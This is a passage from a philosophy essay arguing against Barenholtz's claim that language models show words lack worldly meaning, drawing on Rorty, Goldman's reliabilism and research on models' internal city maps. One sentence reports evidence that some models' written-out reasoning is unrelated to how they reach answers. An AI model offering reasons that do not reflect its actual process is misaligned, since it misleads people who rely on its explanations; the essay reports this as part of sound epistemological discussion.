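The cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz draws a much bolder conclusion from the success of these models. In his May 2026 essay *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, he imagines archaeologists who find clay tablets in an unknown script. Even if someone wrote an algorithm that correctly predicted the right side of each tablet from the left, we would still ask what the symbols mean. He thinks a language model is like this algorithm, except that the texts are ours. It has information about where "red" falls in relation to "orange", "blood" and "firetruck", but none about what red looks like. Since it produces coherent language anyway, he concludes that words don't get their meaning from the world, and that language works by generating more language and, in the end, coordinated action.

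He is right that a system can produce fluent text without perceiving anything, but his conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the tablets turn out to record eclipses. A clerk could learn to predict later entries from earlier ones without looking at the sky, and the tablets would still describe eclipses. The entries would be predictable because eclipses follow a pattern and the scribes recorded them accurately.

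The experiments on cities are evidence that something similar is true of ordinary text. Researchers can read a city's position from a model that learned only from text and check it against a globe. They could not do this unless the text carried information about where cities are. In a reply to the essay, a reader named Phillip Hart made the related point that people created the patterns in language while using words to talk about the world around them.

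Barenholtz could answer that carrying information differs from describing, since tree rings carry information about a tree's age without describing anything. But people use sentences about cities to tell one another where the cities are, and they correct the sentences that are wrong. A language model's ability to continue such sentences without direct experience of the cities is no reason to doubt that people use them this way.

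### An accurate map and a justified answer

Rorty died in 2007, before today's language models existed, so any lesson about them extends his arguments. He accepted the inner representations of Fodor's psychology as long as nobody treated them as a thinker's reasons, and he would have had no more reason to object to a map inside a network. His arguments against the mirror picture concern what justifies a belief, so they don't show that networks lack representations.

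They do imply that an accurate inner map does not by itself justify a model's answers. Suppose a model answers that Rome is farther north than New York, and researchers show that internal latitudes of about 42 and 41 degrees produced this answer. The researchers have explained the answer but have not yet given a skeptical traveler a reason to believe it. To use the activations as evidence, they would first have to know that the latitudes are accurate. If they check the latitudes in an atlas, the atlas already justifies the answer by itself.

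An accurate map doesn't guarantee a true answer either. Williams imagines a model that imitates someone who is bad at geography, and that model would use an accurate map to produce a false sentence.

A model can also output a reason for its answer, such as that Rome has the higher latitude. For Rorty, this reason would matter more than the map, because the traveler can check it and other people would accept it. But a reason justifies someone's belief only if she holds the belief for that reason, and a model may output a good reason that had little to do with how it arrived at its answer. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the reasoning some models write out before answering can be surprisingly unrelated to whether the answer is correct.

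A reliabilist will say that no one needs to state a reason. On Goldman's theory, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. He was writing about people, and philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein think a model's internal state counts as belief-like only if the model uses it and it is accurate, coherent and readable by the same method across different subjects. Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly decline to claim that models know anything. But we can apply Goldman's theory to the traveler instead. If a model reliably gives true answers about geography and she believes them, then a reliable process produced her beliefs.

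On this account, the inner map matters because it affects how widely the model is reliable. Texts seldom compare the latitudes of Omaha and Istanbul, so a model that relies on sentences it has seen may fail on that pair, while one that uses accurate coordinates should succeed on nearly all of the 499,500 pairs among a thousand cities. If researchers have checked the coordinates of many cities against an atlas and shown that the model uses them, they have good evidence that it will be right about pairs nobody has tested. Rorty could accept this evidence because, like other scientific evidence, it relies on observation and experiment rather than on a philosopher's theory of how minds represent.

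He and the reliabilist would still disagree about a traveler who consults the model for the first time and has no idea how accurate it is. She is much like the man with accurate hunches about where the president is, and most people would tell her to check. If she had already seen the model answer hundreds of questions correctly, she could give anyone a reason to trust it, even without knowing that there is a map inside.
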